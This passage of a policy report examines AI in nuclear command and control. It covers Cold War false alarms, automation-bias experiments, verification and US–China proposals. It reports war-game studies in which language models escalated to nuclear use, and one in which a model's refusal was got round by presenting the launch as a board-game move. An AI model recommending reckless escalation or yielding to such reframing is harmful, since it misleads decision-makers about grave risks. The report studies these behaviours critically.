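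The argument from politics is persuasive for a leader who is alive and able to decide, but weaker when the leader expects to be dead, which is the situation Perimeter was built for. A ruler who would never share power with a machine might still want one to avenge him, particularly if he did not trust his officers to do it. Belyakov's memorandum also counts against the claim that nobody wanted automatic retaliation, since it shows that a senior Soviet official wanted his government to take the idea seriously. If Khalin is right, Russia has the equipment for it today.

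Defenders of the promise would say that a limit is most useful before anyone is tempted to cross it. A government gives up little by renouncing a system it has not built. Once its armed forces have bought the system, trained people on it and come to rely on the minutes it saves, making the same promise would mean cancelling it and accepting a disadvantage. An early promise also gives officials who oppose such a system something to cite.

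Perry World House offers some support for acting early. It acknowledges that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new, but argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly, so the capabilities covered by an agreement reached now would still be taking shape for years rather than months. That leaves time to influence how they are used, although no government is yet publicly known to have rejected a nuclear system because of its promise on human control.

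The defenders' argument is strongest for automatic retaliation, which is a real temptation for governments and which the 2022 wording limits fairly clearly. The argument supports the Lima sentence less well. Governments will most likely feel pressure to save time in assessing warnings and preparing options, and China and the United States could both automate much of that work without breaking what they affirmed in Lima. Limiting that automation would require wording like "informing and executing", which the United States has accepted and China has not.

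## Does a person in the chain make a sound decision more likely?

A person in the chain makes a sound decision more likely if they have information that did not come from the machine, and enough time and authority to use it. The published promises on human control don't require any of this.

In the best-known false alarms of the Cold War, officers had other information that helped them. More recent research covers how people respond to advice from software and what advice an AI system might give in a crisis.

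### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching. Eight minutes later NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a George Washington University centre that publishes declassified documents. A phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

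NORAD's computers had treated a missile-launch drill as a real attack, UPI (2019) reports. According to a memo to Carter in the National Security Archive collection, the false warning entered the computer system by mistake, and the system automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The error was in the computer system, and the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. Officers could therefore discover the mistake by checking the sensor data, as long as they could still see it separately from the computer's conclusion.

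The errors of 1980 came from a faulty chip, which inserted the digit 2 into messages from NORAD to other command centres. On 28 May a display at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a display at another centre briefly showed 9,000, according to a declassified document from that June at the National Security Archive. The figures vanished so quickly that nobody put forces on alert. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, although no other centre had a warning on its screens.

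The officers on duty that night also had direct data from the satellites and some of the radars, which showed no attack, and NORAD told them within minutes that it had detected nothing. The alert still lasted about half an hour. This false alarm gave the officers good reason to distrust the screens. Yet when the same fault produced almost the same display three days later, some crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

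Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might occasionally produce misleading signals. But he saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action because of them, according to Time. The events show only that nobody took an irreversible step when direct sensor data gave the officers good reason not to. Following their procedures, the officers still moved some way towards war readiness while better information was available.

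On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, RFE/RL reports. He decided it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that a real American attack would have begun with far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launches.

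The radar could not help for some minutes, so Petrov had to decide before he could be sure. He could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed, according to an article in the National Security Archive collection. A programmer could have written a rule to ignore an attack by five missiles, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand, and an enemy who learned of the rule could have attacked with five missiles.

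Petrov may not have prevented a war alone, though popular accounts often credit him with doing so. An account reposted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) describes an automatic alert that had already gone to the Soviet general staff. If that is right, his superiors could also have doubted the warning, or acted on it without him.

### What these cases cannot prove

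These cases are weak evidence of how reliable people are. If an officer had believed a false alarm and a leader had launched missiles in response, there might be nobody left to record it, so the record includes only cases that ended well. The record of smaller errors is also incomplete. NORAD estimated that its own equipment produced a false message two or three times a year, but it did not log these events before June 1980.

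All the alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. The cases are evidence that people can reject a false alarm, but nobody knows whether the same people would have recognised a real attack.

It is also unclear how much human judgement mattered in these cases. A simple program that required both satellites and radar to detect missiles would probably have rejected the 1983 alarm too. Petrov and the American officers all had a second source of information, which a program could also use.

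### How much a second source adds

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at a given moment is 1 in 100,000. A satellite system detects 99% of real attacks, but also raises an alarm in 1 of every 10,000 moments without an attack.

In a million such moments there would be ten attacks, and the system would detect practically all of them. It would also raise about 100 false alarms. Only about ten of the 110 alarms would be real, so any single alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. The chance is this low because, although the system makes few errors, attacks are much rarer still.

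A second warning system, using radar, could have the same error rates as the satellite and make its mistakes independently. An alarm from either system is 9,900 times as likely during an attack as at any other time (0.99 divided by 0.0001), so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 9,900. The satellite alarm raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 to 10, and a radar alarm then raises them to about 980 to 1.

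| What the officer knows (invented numbers) | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| The satellite system has raised an alarm | 9% |
| The same, and a colleague who saw only that alarm has confirmed it | 9% |
| The radar has also raised an alarm | 99.9% |
| The radar has had time to detect missiles and shows none | 0.1% |
| Both have raised an alarm, but one in ten of the satellite's false alarms comes from a fault that also triggers the radar's | About 50% |
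| Only the satellite system has raised an alarm, during a crisis in which the prior chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

A colleague who sees only the satellite system's output adds no information by confirming it. The colleague can still refuse to act on a 9% chance of an attack. That is a real safeguard, but it depends on knowing the chance is that low. Someone who remembers only that the system detects 99% of attacks may think an alarm means an attack is nearly certain.

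The benefit of a second sensor is easily lost. If both sensors send their data through the same computer, as in the shared-fault example, two alarms may be hardly better than a coin toss at indicating a real attack. This strengthens the case against showing a president one merged answer.

The prior chance of an attack matters just as much, and it depends on politics. A false alarm is most convincing in a crisis, when a mistake would also be most dangerous. Petrov's false alarm came during high tension, after the destruction of an aircraft with 269 civilians on board. A person who follows events can take this context into account, and can also notice something odd about the supposed attack, as Petrov did. But fear can make the same person overestimate the chance of an attack, and then even an unreliable alarm will seem conclusive.

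### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Automation bias could lead people to accept a machine's answer and ignore a second source. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from software. Researchers have measured both in a military task, but not in nuclear warning.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they received advice from what they were told was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in training.

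People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overrate it. However, their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes that followed good advice, so these rates show how much people relied on AI more than how often it misled them.

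The follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates the two. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The study compares them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. It measures the two errors using only the easier rounds, in which participants could have checked the answer themselves.

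The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when they looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task. Rejecting correct advice was much more common. Both groups did so in about 45% of trials, although some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

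The more common error in judging a missile warning is to doubt a real attack, which is also less dangerous than believing a false alarm. If an officer doubts a real attack, the country may lose its missile silos, but its submarines might still be able to retaliate. Believing a false alarm could help start a nuclear war. Human judgment loses this advantage when the software correctly reports no attack and the crew overrides it.

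The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but it isn't clear that training caused it. The civilians took the test in 2022, when AI tools were less familiar, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and they were years away from a post like Petrov's.

Both experiments may also understate automation bias in a warning centre. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they could compare the two and perhaps felt inclined to defend their own. Operators at a warning console usually see the machine's output first. The design also could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the software raised no alarm.

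Very accurate software may also make human error more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. American officers in 1980 were used to dismissing signals because most were harmless. If AI filtered out nearly all the harmless ones, officers might be more inclined to believe the few false alarms that remained.

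### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could enter the chain by summarising intelligence or drafting options for a leader. Researchers have had these models play crisis games to see what advice they might give.

In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues let language models run invented countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

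*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with language models that separately simulated those teams in the same fictional US–China crisis. The scenario had no nuclear options, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Such a model could therefore badly mislead a staff that used it to predict how a particular foreign leader would react.

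Three studies from 2026 tested newer models on nuclear decisions. One is the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by a scholar at King's College London, reports a tournament. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) examines how language affects a single launch decision.

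| Study | Models and design | Nuclear results | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Three models play rival leaders in 21 games with 329 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games; threats of strategic strikes in 76% | The side that escalates further gains territory |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios; about 380,000 answers | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers on escalation, depending on the model | The answer often changes when the same question is repeated |
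| Touchent | Nine models make one decision; 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language | Launches in 0% to 100% of runs | Launching always wins, and the enemy cannot retaliate |

Payne's 95% figure is the share of games with tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons used on or near a battlefield. Most of those games stopped well short of full strategic war, which occurred three times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and in the other two games a rule that simulates accidents turned a less extreme choice by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into a full attack. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

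GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. If a model that advises a president behaved similarly, its advice might be most aggressive in the last minutes before missiles land. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have contributed to the difference.

The game's rules are a serious reason not to read the 95% as a forecast. Escalating further than the opponent wins territory, and enough territory wins the game, so a model that uses nuclear weapons may simply be playing well. Payne acknowledges that the victory conditions are artificial and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also considers whether the Cold War setting prompted the models to act out a familiar history, and answers that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting.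 That is a reasonable reply about the setting, but the rules still reward escalation.

Touchent's game gives the model an even stronger incentive to use nuclear weapons, because the opponent has none. Touchent designed it this way to test whether a model will hold back when the rules give it no reason to. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game.

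In the scenario where its side was already winning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. In a separate test, Touchent kept the question in English and changed only the language Sonnet had to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Two allied governments using different languages could therefore get opposite advice from the same model on the same question.

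All three studies included GPT-5.2, but their results for it differ widely. It seldom used nuclear weapons in Payne's games without a deadline, but launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, no model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in more than 23% of its answers on escalation, and actual use was rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and was also the model most likely to choose no escalation at all. None of these percentages is a general tendency that a government could expect to see in its own command centre.

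The models' inconsistency is more useful evidence than the percentages. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt had added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. An adviser who consulted a model once would see a single confident recommendation, and might not learn that asking again or rewording the question would have produced a different one.

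It is also hard to say how much worse the models are than people, because Payne's tournament had no human players. Leaders in real nuclear crises seem to have been far more restrained, but Payne points out that the historical record has the same bias as the record of false alarms, since it contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. People might also use nuclear weapons under pressures that no leader has yet faced.

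So these games cannot predict what an AI adviser would recommend in a real crisis. But they give a reason to doubt that a person at the end of the chain is a sufficient safeguard, because that person may not know how arbitrary the AI's recommendation was.

### People make mistakes too

Supporters of decision software can reply that human judgement is no better. In 1979, people at NORAD took only eight minutes to conclude that a drill was an attack. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

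The Vincennes case strongly supports giving people good software. It is a weaker argument for removing the people, because a combat system that was right about one airliner may be wrong about the next. In the probability example, an AI system that examined the radar data separately could be as useful as a human expert who did the same. It would be most useful to an officer who could compare its conclusion with another source and had been trained to disagree with either.

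A reckless or unlawful order starts with the person who has the authority to launch, so human control at the top does nothing to prevent it. Other people in the chain may prevent it, because an adviser can argue against the order and an officer can question whether it is lawful. No experiment in this field seems to have tested how often they would. But software that automatically carried out any order with a valid code would give them no chance to object, so the danger of a reckless leader is a reason to keep people at the later steps.

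The best argument for AI is that it could give people more time to think, but experience in conventional war is not encouraging. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, American targeting software that brought commanders information in minutes instead of hours or days during the 2026 war against Iran. The armed forces used the saved time to attack thousands of targets in a short period.

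The argument for decision support is stronger for nuclear warnings than for most military uses, because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline and any minutes saved could give the president longer to decide.

However, it matters how the software saves time. If it calculates trajectories faster, or brings the satellite and radar reports to the president sooner, he would have more time to consider the same evidence. But a program that saves two minutes by acting on the satellite alarm before the radar can confirm it would give him more time with much less evidence. With the invented numbers above, he would be considering a 9% chance of attack when a short wait could have changed it to 99.9% or 0.1%.

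## Can anyone check that the promise is kept, and what would strengthen it?

No outsider can check directly whether a government keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons. None of the published promises provides for inspections, and inspectors would struggle to prove much about software that its owner can change the next day. Governments could still offer indirect evidence through their laws, procedures and exercises.

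Several proposals from 2026 would add clearer definitions, a military hotline or internal safety reviews. None would let a foreign government examine a launch system, so their value depends on what a promise can achieve without inspection.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles and bombers, watched each other's bases by satellite and sent inspectors to check some of what the other side had declared. Missile silos take a long time to build and are visible from space, so a government that tried to build many in secret ran a high risk of discovery.

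Human control leaves no such trace. A single setting may determine whether a system waits for approval or acts unless stopped. Inspectors might find a system that waits for approval in a command post in the morning, and the crew could replace it with the other version that evening. The government could also run a copy at a site the inspectors don't know about. The journalists who studied Russia's Kosvinsky Kamen command post could estimate how much steel went into it, but they couldn't tell whether the equipment inside would wait for an officer's order.

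Inspectors could check whether a government has changed its software without reading it. The government would give them a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if anyone alters a line. A year later, they could recalculate the code to see whether the same program was on the machine they inspected. They still wouldn't know what the program does, whether the government actually relies on another machine, or whether the officer at the console has time to disagree with the program.

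Secrecy is harder to overcome. Anyone who learns which sensors feed a warning centre, how long it waits for confirmation and which links carry the launch order also learns what to jam, deceive or destroy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Perry World House cites, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the monitored state. It may be impossible to do both for nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over one another's weapons.

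How much this matters depends on what a government would gain by cheating. Hidden missiles give it a military advantage, but a hidden system for automatic retaliation deters nobody because the adversary doesn't know about it. The Soviet proposal of the 1980s included telling the adversary when the system was on. A leader might still want a secret system to ensure revenge. But the temptation to cheat is probably greater with programs used for warning and advice, because one that saves two minutes is just as useful if no other country knows about it.

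### What a government could show instead

Laws and doctrine are the easiest evidence to publish, but they show little about what happens in a command post, and procedures would show more. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine separates nuclear command and control, meaning the president's exercise of authority over the weapons, from the NC3 systems that support it. A government could therefore describe who has to confirm a warning, and whether that person sees the raw sensor reports or only a summary, without identifying any satellite or radio link.

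Such a description needs a baseline. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, a human in the loop has historically checked and analysed what the systems report, dealt with technical faults and made the launch decision. Governments could say which of these jobs people still do. It would be worth knowing if software had taken over the checking and analysis, even if a president still made the decision.

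Two governments could also promise to test any AI in their warning networks against the same published standard, for example on how it handles signals unlike anything in its training data. Neither would have to publish its results, but each would know what the other claimed to have tested. Much military AI comes from companies, so the standards and tests for it are already partly public. Perry World House thinks this makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme.

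Exercises could show whether people can disagree with the software. Staff might practise with their AI tools switched off, or receive a deliberately wrong summary alongside correct radar data. A government could announce that it runs such exercises, and perhaps let foreign officers watch one that used invented data. It would be very unlikely to publish how often its officers were fooled, since an enemy could use the figure.

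A government could stage all of this, but keeping up a false account across laws, manuals, tests and exercises for many years is harder than repeating one false sentence. Foreign intelligence services can also compare the public account with what they learn secretly.

### Rules at home

The United States appears to be the only nuclear-armed state with a statute on the human role in a nuclear launch in the age of AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, requires "positive human actions" in a launch, but only as a statement of policy with no penalty. Congress can still give the requirement some force because it approves the money for new command systems each year and can question the generals who want them. Three months after the act became law, the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a group that favours a restrained American foreign policy, published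 an analysis that still recommended making a human in the loop a requirement of federal law.

Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence bill in April 2023. It would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for one, with an autonomous system outside "meaningful human control". This would have been stricter than a statement of policy, because officials who spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend are breaking the law. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

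Britain, France and China do not appear to have comparable laws. The British and French commitments are only government policy, so either government could change its commitment without passing a law, although British ministers would probably have to explain the change to Parliament.

China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so even a Chinese statute might add little to an instruction from Xi. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI. Having one clear office may make it easier for Chinese diplomats to prepare for talks, but they do not run the missile force.

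### Confidence-building or arms control?

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not limit what either country may develop, and they include no verification or enforcement. She would judge them by whether they help the rivals understand each other better and communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate.

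Lonergan makes a comparison with the Cold War but notes that the politics and the technology are different now. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cites two agreements from that period as models for AI. The first is the Hotline Agreement of 1963, which gave Washington and Moscow a direct teletype line after the Cuban missile crisis. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were going to help a damaged US ship, because Soviet officers might otherwise have misread the flights.

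The second, the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, is closer to the promise on human control. Each government agreed to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, "as it deems necessary", and to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement was legally binding but had no inspectors, so neither side could check whether the other had improved its safeguards. The duty to notify was easier to check, because a side that learned of a serious incident and had received no message knew that the other had failed to send one.

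The Lima statement does not meet Lonergan's standard very well. Each country learned from it that the other accepted a principle, but not how the other puts that principle into practice. Scharre and Depp, two American analysts who had called for such a commitment, consider China's agreement a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

American specialists disagree about how ambitious that work should be. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, wanted the talks to seek agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo suggested red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire's approach treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and that even Triolo's red lines are more than the next phase can deliver.

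### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai nonetheless include red lines among their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in the same month that Xi visited Washington. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

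Sisson's main proposal covers attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, which the existing promises leave out. According to The Straits Times, she argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those systems or on the other country's strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control.

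The rule would still permit the attack if an officer ordered it. It could also make the victim of an accidental attack quicker to assume that it was deliberate, because both governments would have promised that only people start such attacks. The governments would therefore need a reliable way to report an accident, which Jiang's proposed military hotline is meant to provide.

Jiang also wants explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Another of Jiang's proposals is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* shows how hard it might be to agree on a definition. The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue wrote parallel glossaries, one American and one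 Chinese, so that each team could understand what the other meant. The two governments could likewise begin by exchanging their own definitions of human control. This would take little effort and would reveal where they differ, but it would also make those differences harder to ignore.

The hotline has the weakest record. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by The Straits Times, says no Chinese official wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the article in which she made this point, alludes in its title to a familiar Chinese complaint that crisis channels encourage American forces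 to take risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a fast driver.

Regular meetings may suit China better than an emergency hotline. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum like the one the two countries have for incidents at sea. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Officials could use the meetings to agree in advance on what a warning message should contain and who may send it, so a duty officer would not have to wait for Xi.

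Even modest measures of this kind face the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look threatening to another. A Chinese official, for example, might see an American request to define human control as an attempt to find out how fast China can retaliate. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a response to Sisson, that the United States and China have to overcome this dilemma before confidence-building can work.

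### Fail-safe reviews and public reports

A fail-safe review avoids that suspicion because each government examines only its own system. Reviewers with security clearance look for ways an accident, a false warning or an intruder could lead to nuclear use, and the government fixes what they find. In February 2026, five organisations called on every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards, including through such reviews (European Leadership Network, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*, 2026). They stressed that states can do this without negotiation, a treaty or verification.

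The signatories include a former head of India's Strategic Forces Command, a retired Pakistani general and the president of the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank that co-sponsored the appeal. They speak for themselves, not their governments, but people from all these countries rarely back the same nuclear proposal. The United States has already accepted the basic idea, since Congress ordered a review of the American system in the defence act for 2022.

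The appeal also asked the five nuclear-weapon states for a joint statement at the 2026 NPT conference. They do not appear to have issued one, and Russia had ruled out working on risk reduction in that group.

A review could do more for safety than another statement on human control, because it would cover the sensors, software and procedures where a mistake is likely to start. But other countries would learn almost nothing from it unless the government published a summary. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball (2026), the executive director of the Arms Control Association, calls for regular reports on how the armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

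Independent domestic auditors with security clearance and a duty to report to the legislature seem feasible in a democracy. Foreign auditors would face the same secrecy problem as inspectors. Regular reports are more realistic, since Russia and the United States have each described their policy on human control in an NPT report. A useful report would separate low-risk uses of AI from the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), for instance, describes benefits in planning and predictive maintenance, where software forecasts when a part will fail. A government could probably disclose its maintenance software without much worry, which would leave fewer uses for other countries to guess about.

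In a project launched in 2026, Perry World House is still looking for measures of this sort that Beijing, different American administrations and the other nuclear powers might accept. It expects more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on many other parts of either field. That may be too hopeful after the NPT conference, but the project's emphasis on what China would accept is sensible, because most of the other proposals start from American or European ideas of openness.

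| Proposal | What other countries would learn | Main cost | Response so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people may start cyberattacks on NC3 | That the other side accepts the limit | Slower cyber operations; admits that such attacks are possible | Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly endorsed it |
| Shared definition of human control | How much automation each side considers acceptable | Less freedom to interpret the promise | Neither has publicly endorsed it |
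| Military hotline for AI incidents | That an incident was an accident, or is under investigation | Little money; admits a failure to a rival | Not endorsed, though both have agreed on a general AI incident channel |
| Common testing standards | What each side claims to test | Time and money for tests; some loss of secrecy | No known government commitment |
| National fail-safe reviews | Little, unless the government publishes a summary | Staff time and repairs | Ordered by Congress in the United States; no joint statement by the five |
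| Regular reports and independent audits | Which uses of AI a government admits to | Some loss of secrecy | Two governments have reported on policy; no known audits of this kind |

The United States, China and Russia may now have a place to discuss these ideas. On 19 November 2026, they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts in their arsenals. But China dropped earlier nuclear talks with Washington after a single meeting in 2023, citing arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington broke off its talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine.

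### Does a promise matter if nobody can check it?

A promise can change what a government builds even if foreigners never see the result. Armed forces turn policy into technical requirements, so if the policy says that a person must approve a step, engineers have to give that person a screen, the relevant information and a way to refuse. A commitment from the president also gives busy officials a reason to pay attention to AI. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that nuclear specialists felt they had many other problems and wondered why they needed to discuss it.

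There is only a little evidence for this effect. The American commitment survived the change from Biden to Trump with nearly the same wording, which suggests that it had become part of official policy. But it may have survived because the armed forces wanted to keep people in control anyway. Stronger evidence would be a programme that officials changed or cancelled because of the promise, but no such case is publicly known.

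Reputation is a weaker restraint, because a government suffers only if others discover the breach. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, which also has no inspectors. Governments can also stop acting on a promise without suffering much for it. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* notes that the United States has not rescinded the Political Declaration of 2023, yet the work to carry it out seems largely to have stopped.

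Domestic law is easier to check, at least in a country with an independent legislature. Congress would have to repeal the American provision in public, which would give other countries some warning. But the Pentagon could secretly adopt a very loose interpretation of "positive human actions" without any change to the text of the law.

The opposite worry is that a promise restrains only the governments that keep it. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes this case in *AI Dialogue with China*, using the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. The signatories designed their navies around the limits. When Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s, the others had planned for restrictions that Japan no longer observed. The institute advises talking to China but not signing any agreement.

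A navy that builds fewer battleships is weaker if its rival cheats, but a president who keeps the launch decision loses little if a rival hands its own to a machine. Cheating is a stronger concern for warning and advice, where automation might save time. Even there, a government that keeps independent human checks is less likely to act on a false alarm of its own. It is still exposed to its rival's false alarms, and only the rival's safeguards can reduce that danger.

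## How does AI-assisted chemical and biological risk differ from AI in nuclear command?

The nuclear promise covers how governments use weapons they already have. With chemical and biological weapons, the main worry is that AI will help someone acquire a weapon that nearly every government has agreed to ban. A president can keep the nuclear promise by personally making the launch decision, but a government that promised to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with a poison or a virus would depend on companies, laboratories and the police.

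The size of the danger depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful task with an AI system than with other available tools. Researchers have measured large uplift when beginners work on biology problems at a computer, but no clear uplift when they do the laboratory work themselves. There is less evidence on chemical weapons.

### What the two treaties ban

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons. Article I covers biological agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", unless their type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose such as medicine. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of banned germs. According to the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons*, a commentary from the US Military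 Academy at West Point, the criterion covers all biological agents and technologies, including those discovered later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, takes the same approach. It bans toxic chemicals and their precursors unless the owner holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that fit that purpose.

Both treaties therefore cover weapons that people develop with AI. A government whose scientists plan a weapon with a language model breaks the treaty just as it would if they had used a textbook. By contrast, the NPT accepts that five states have nuclear weapons, and no treaty requires a person to make the launch decision.

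NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a competition for young specialists, argues that new technology is outpacing the BWC's definition and creating an "accountability vacuum". One of its examples, AI that helps design highly targeted agents, is weak because a targeted agent with no peaceful purpose is still a biological weapon under Article I. The paper makes a better case for extending the treaty to cover infrastructure damage and combined cyber and biological threats, since an attacker might corrupt a laboratory's data without releasing any agent.

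A larger gap is that the treaties bind governments, not a person using a chatbot at home. Members must pass their own laws to ban individuals from doing what the treaties prohibit. The CWC also forbids members to help "anyone" do what it prohibits. The BWC forbids them to transfer biological weapons to any recipient, but its ban on helping others make them mentions only states and international organisations. Neither treaty sets out what an AI company must do when a customer asks a suspicious question.

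The BWC also does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, although the Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans their use in war. The nuclear promise has the opposite gap, since it covers only use, not possession.

### Inspections under one treaty only

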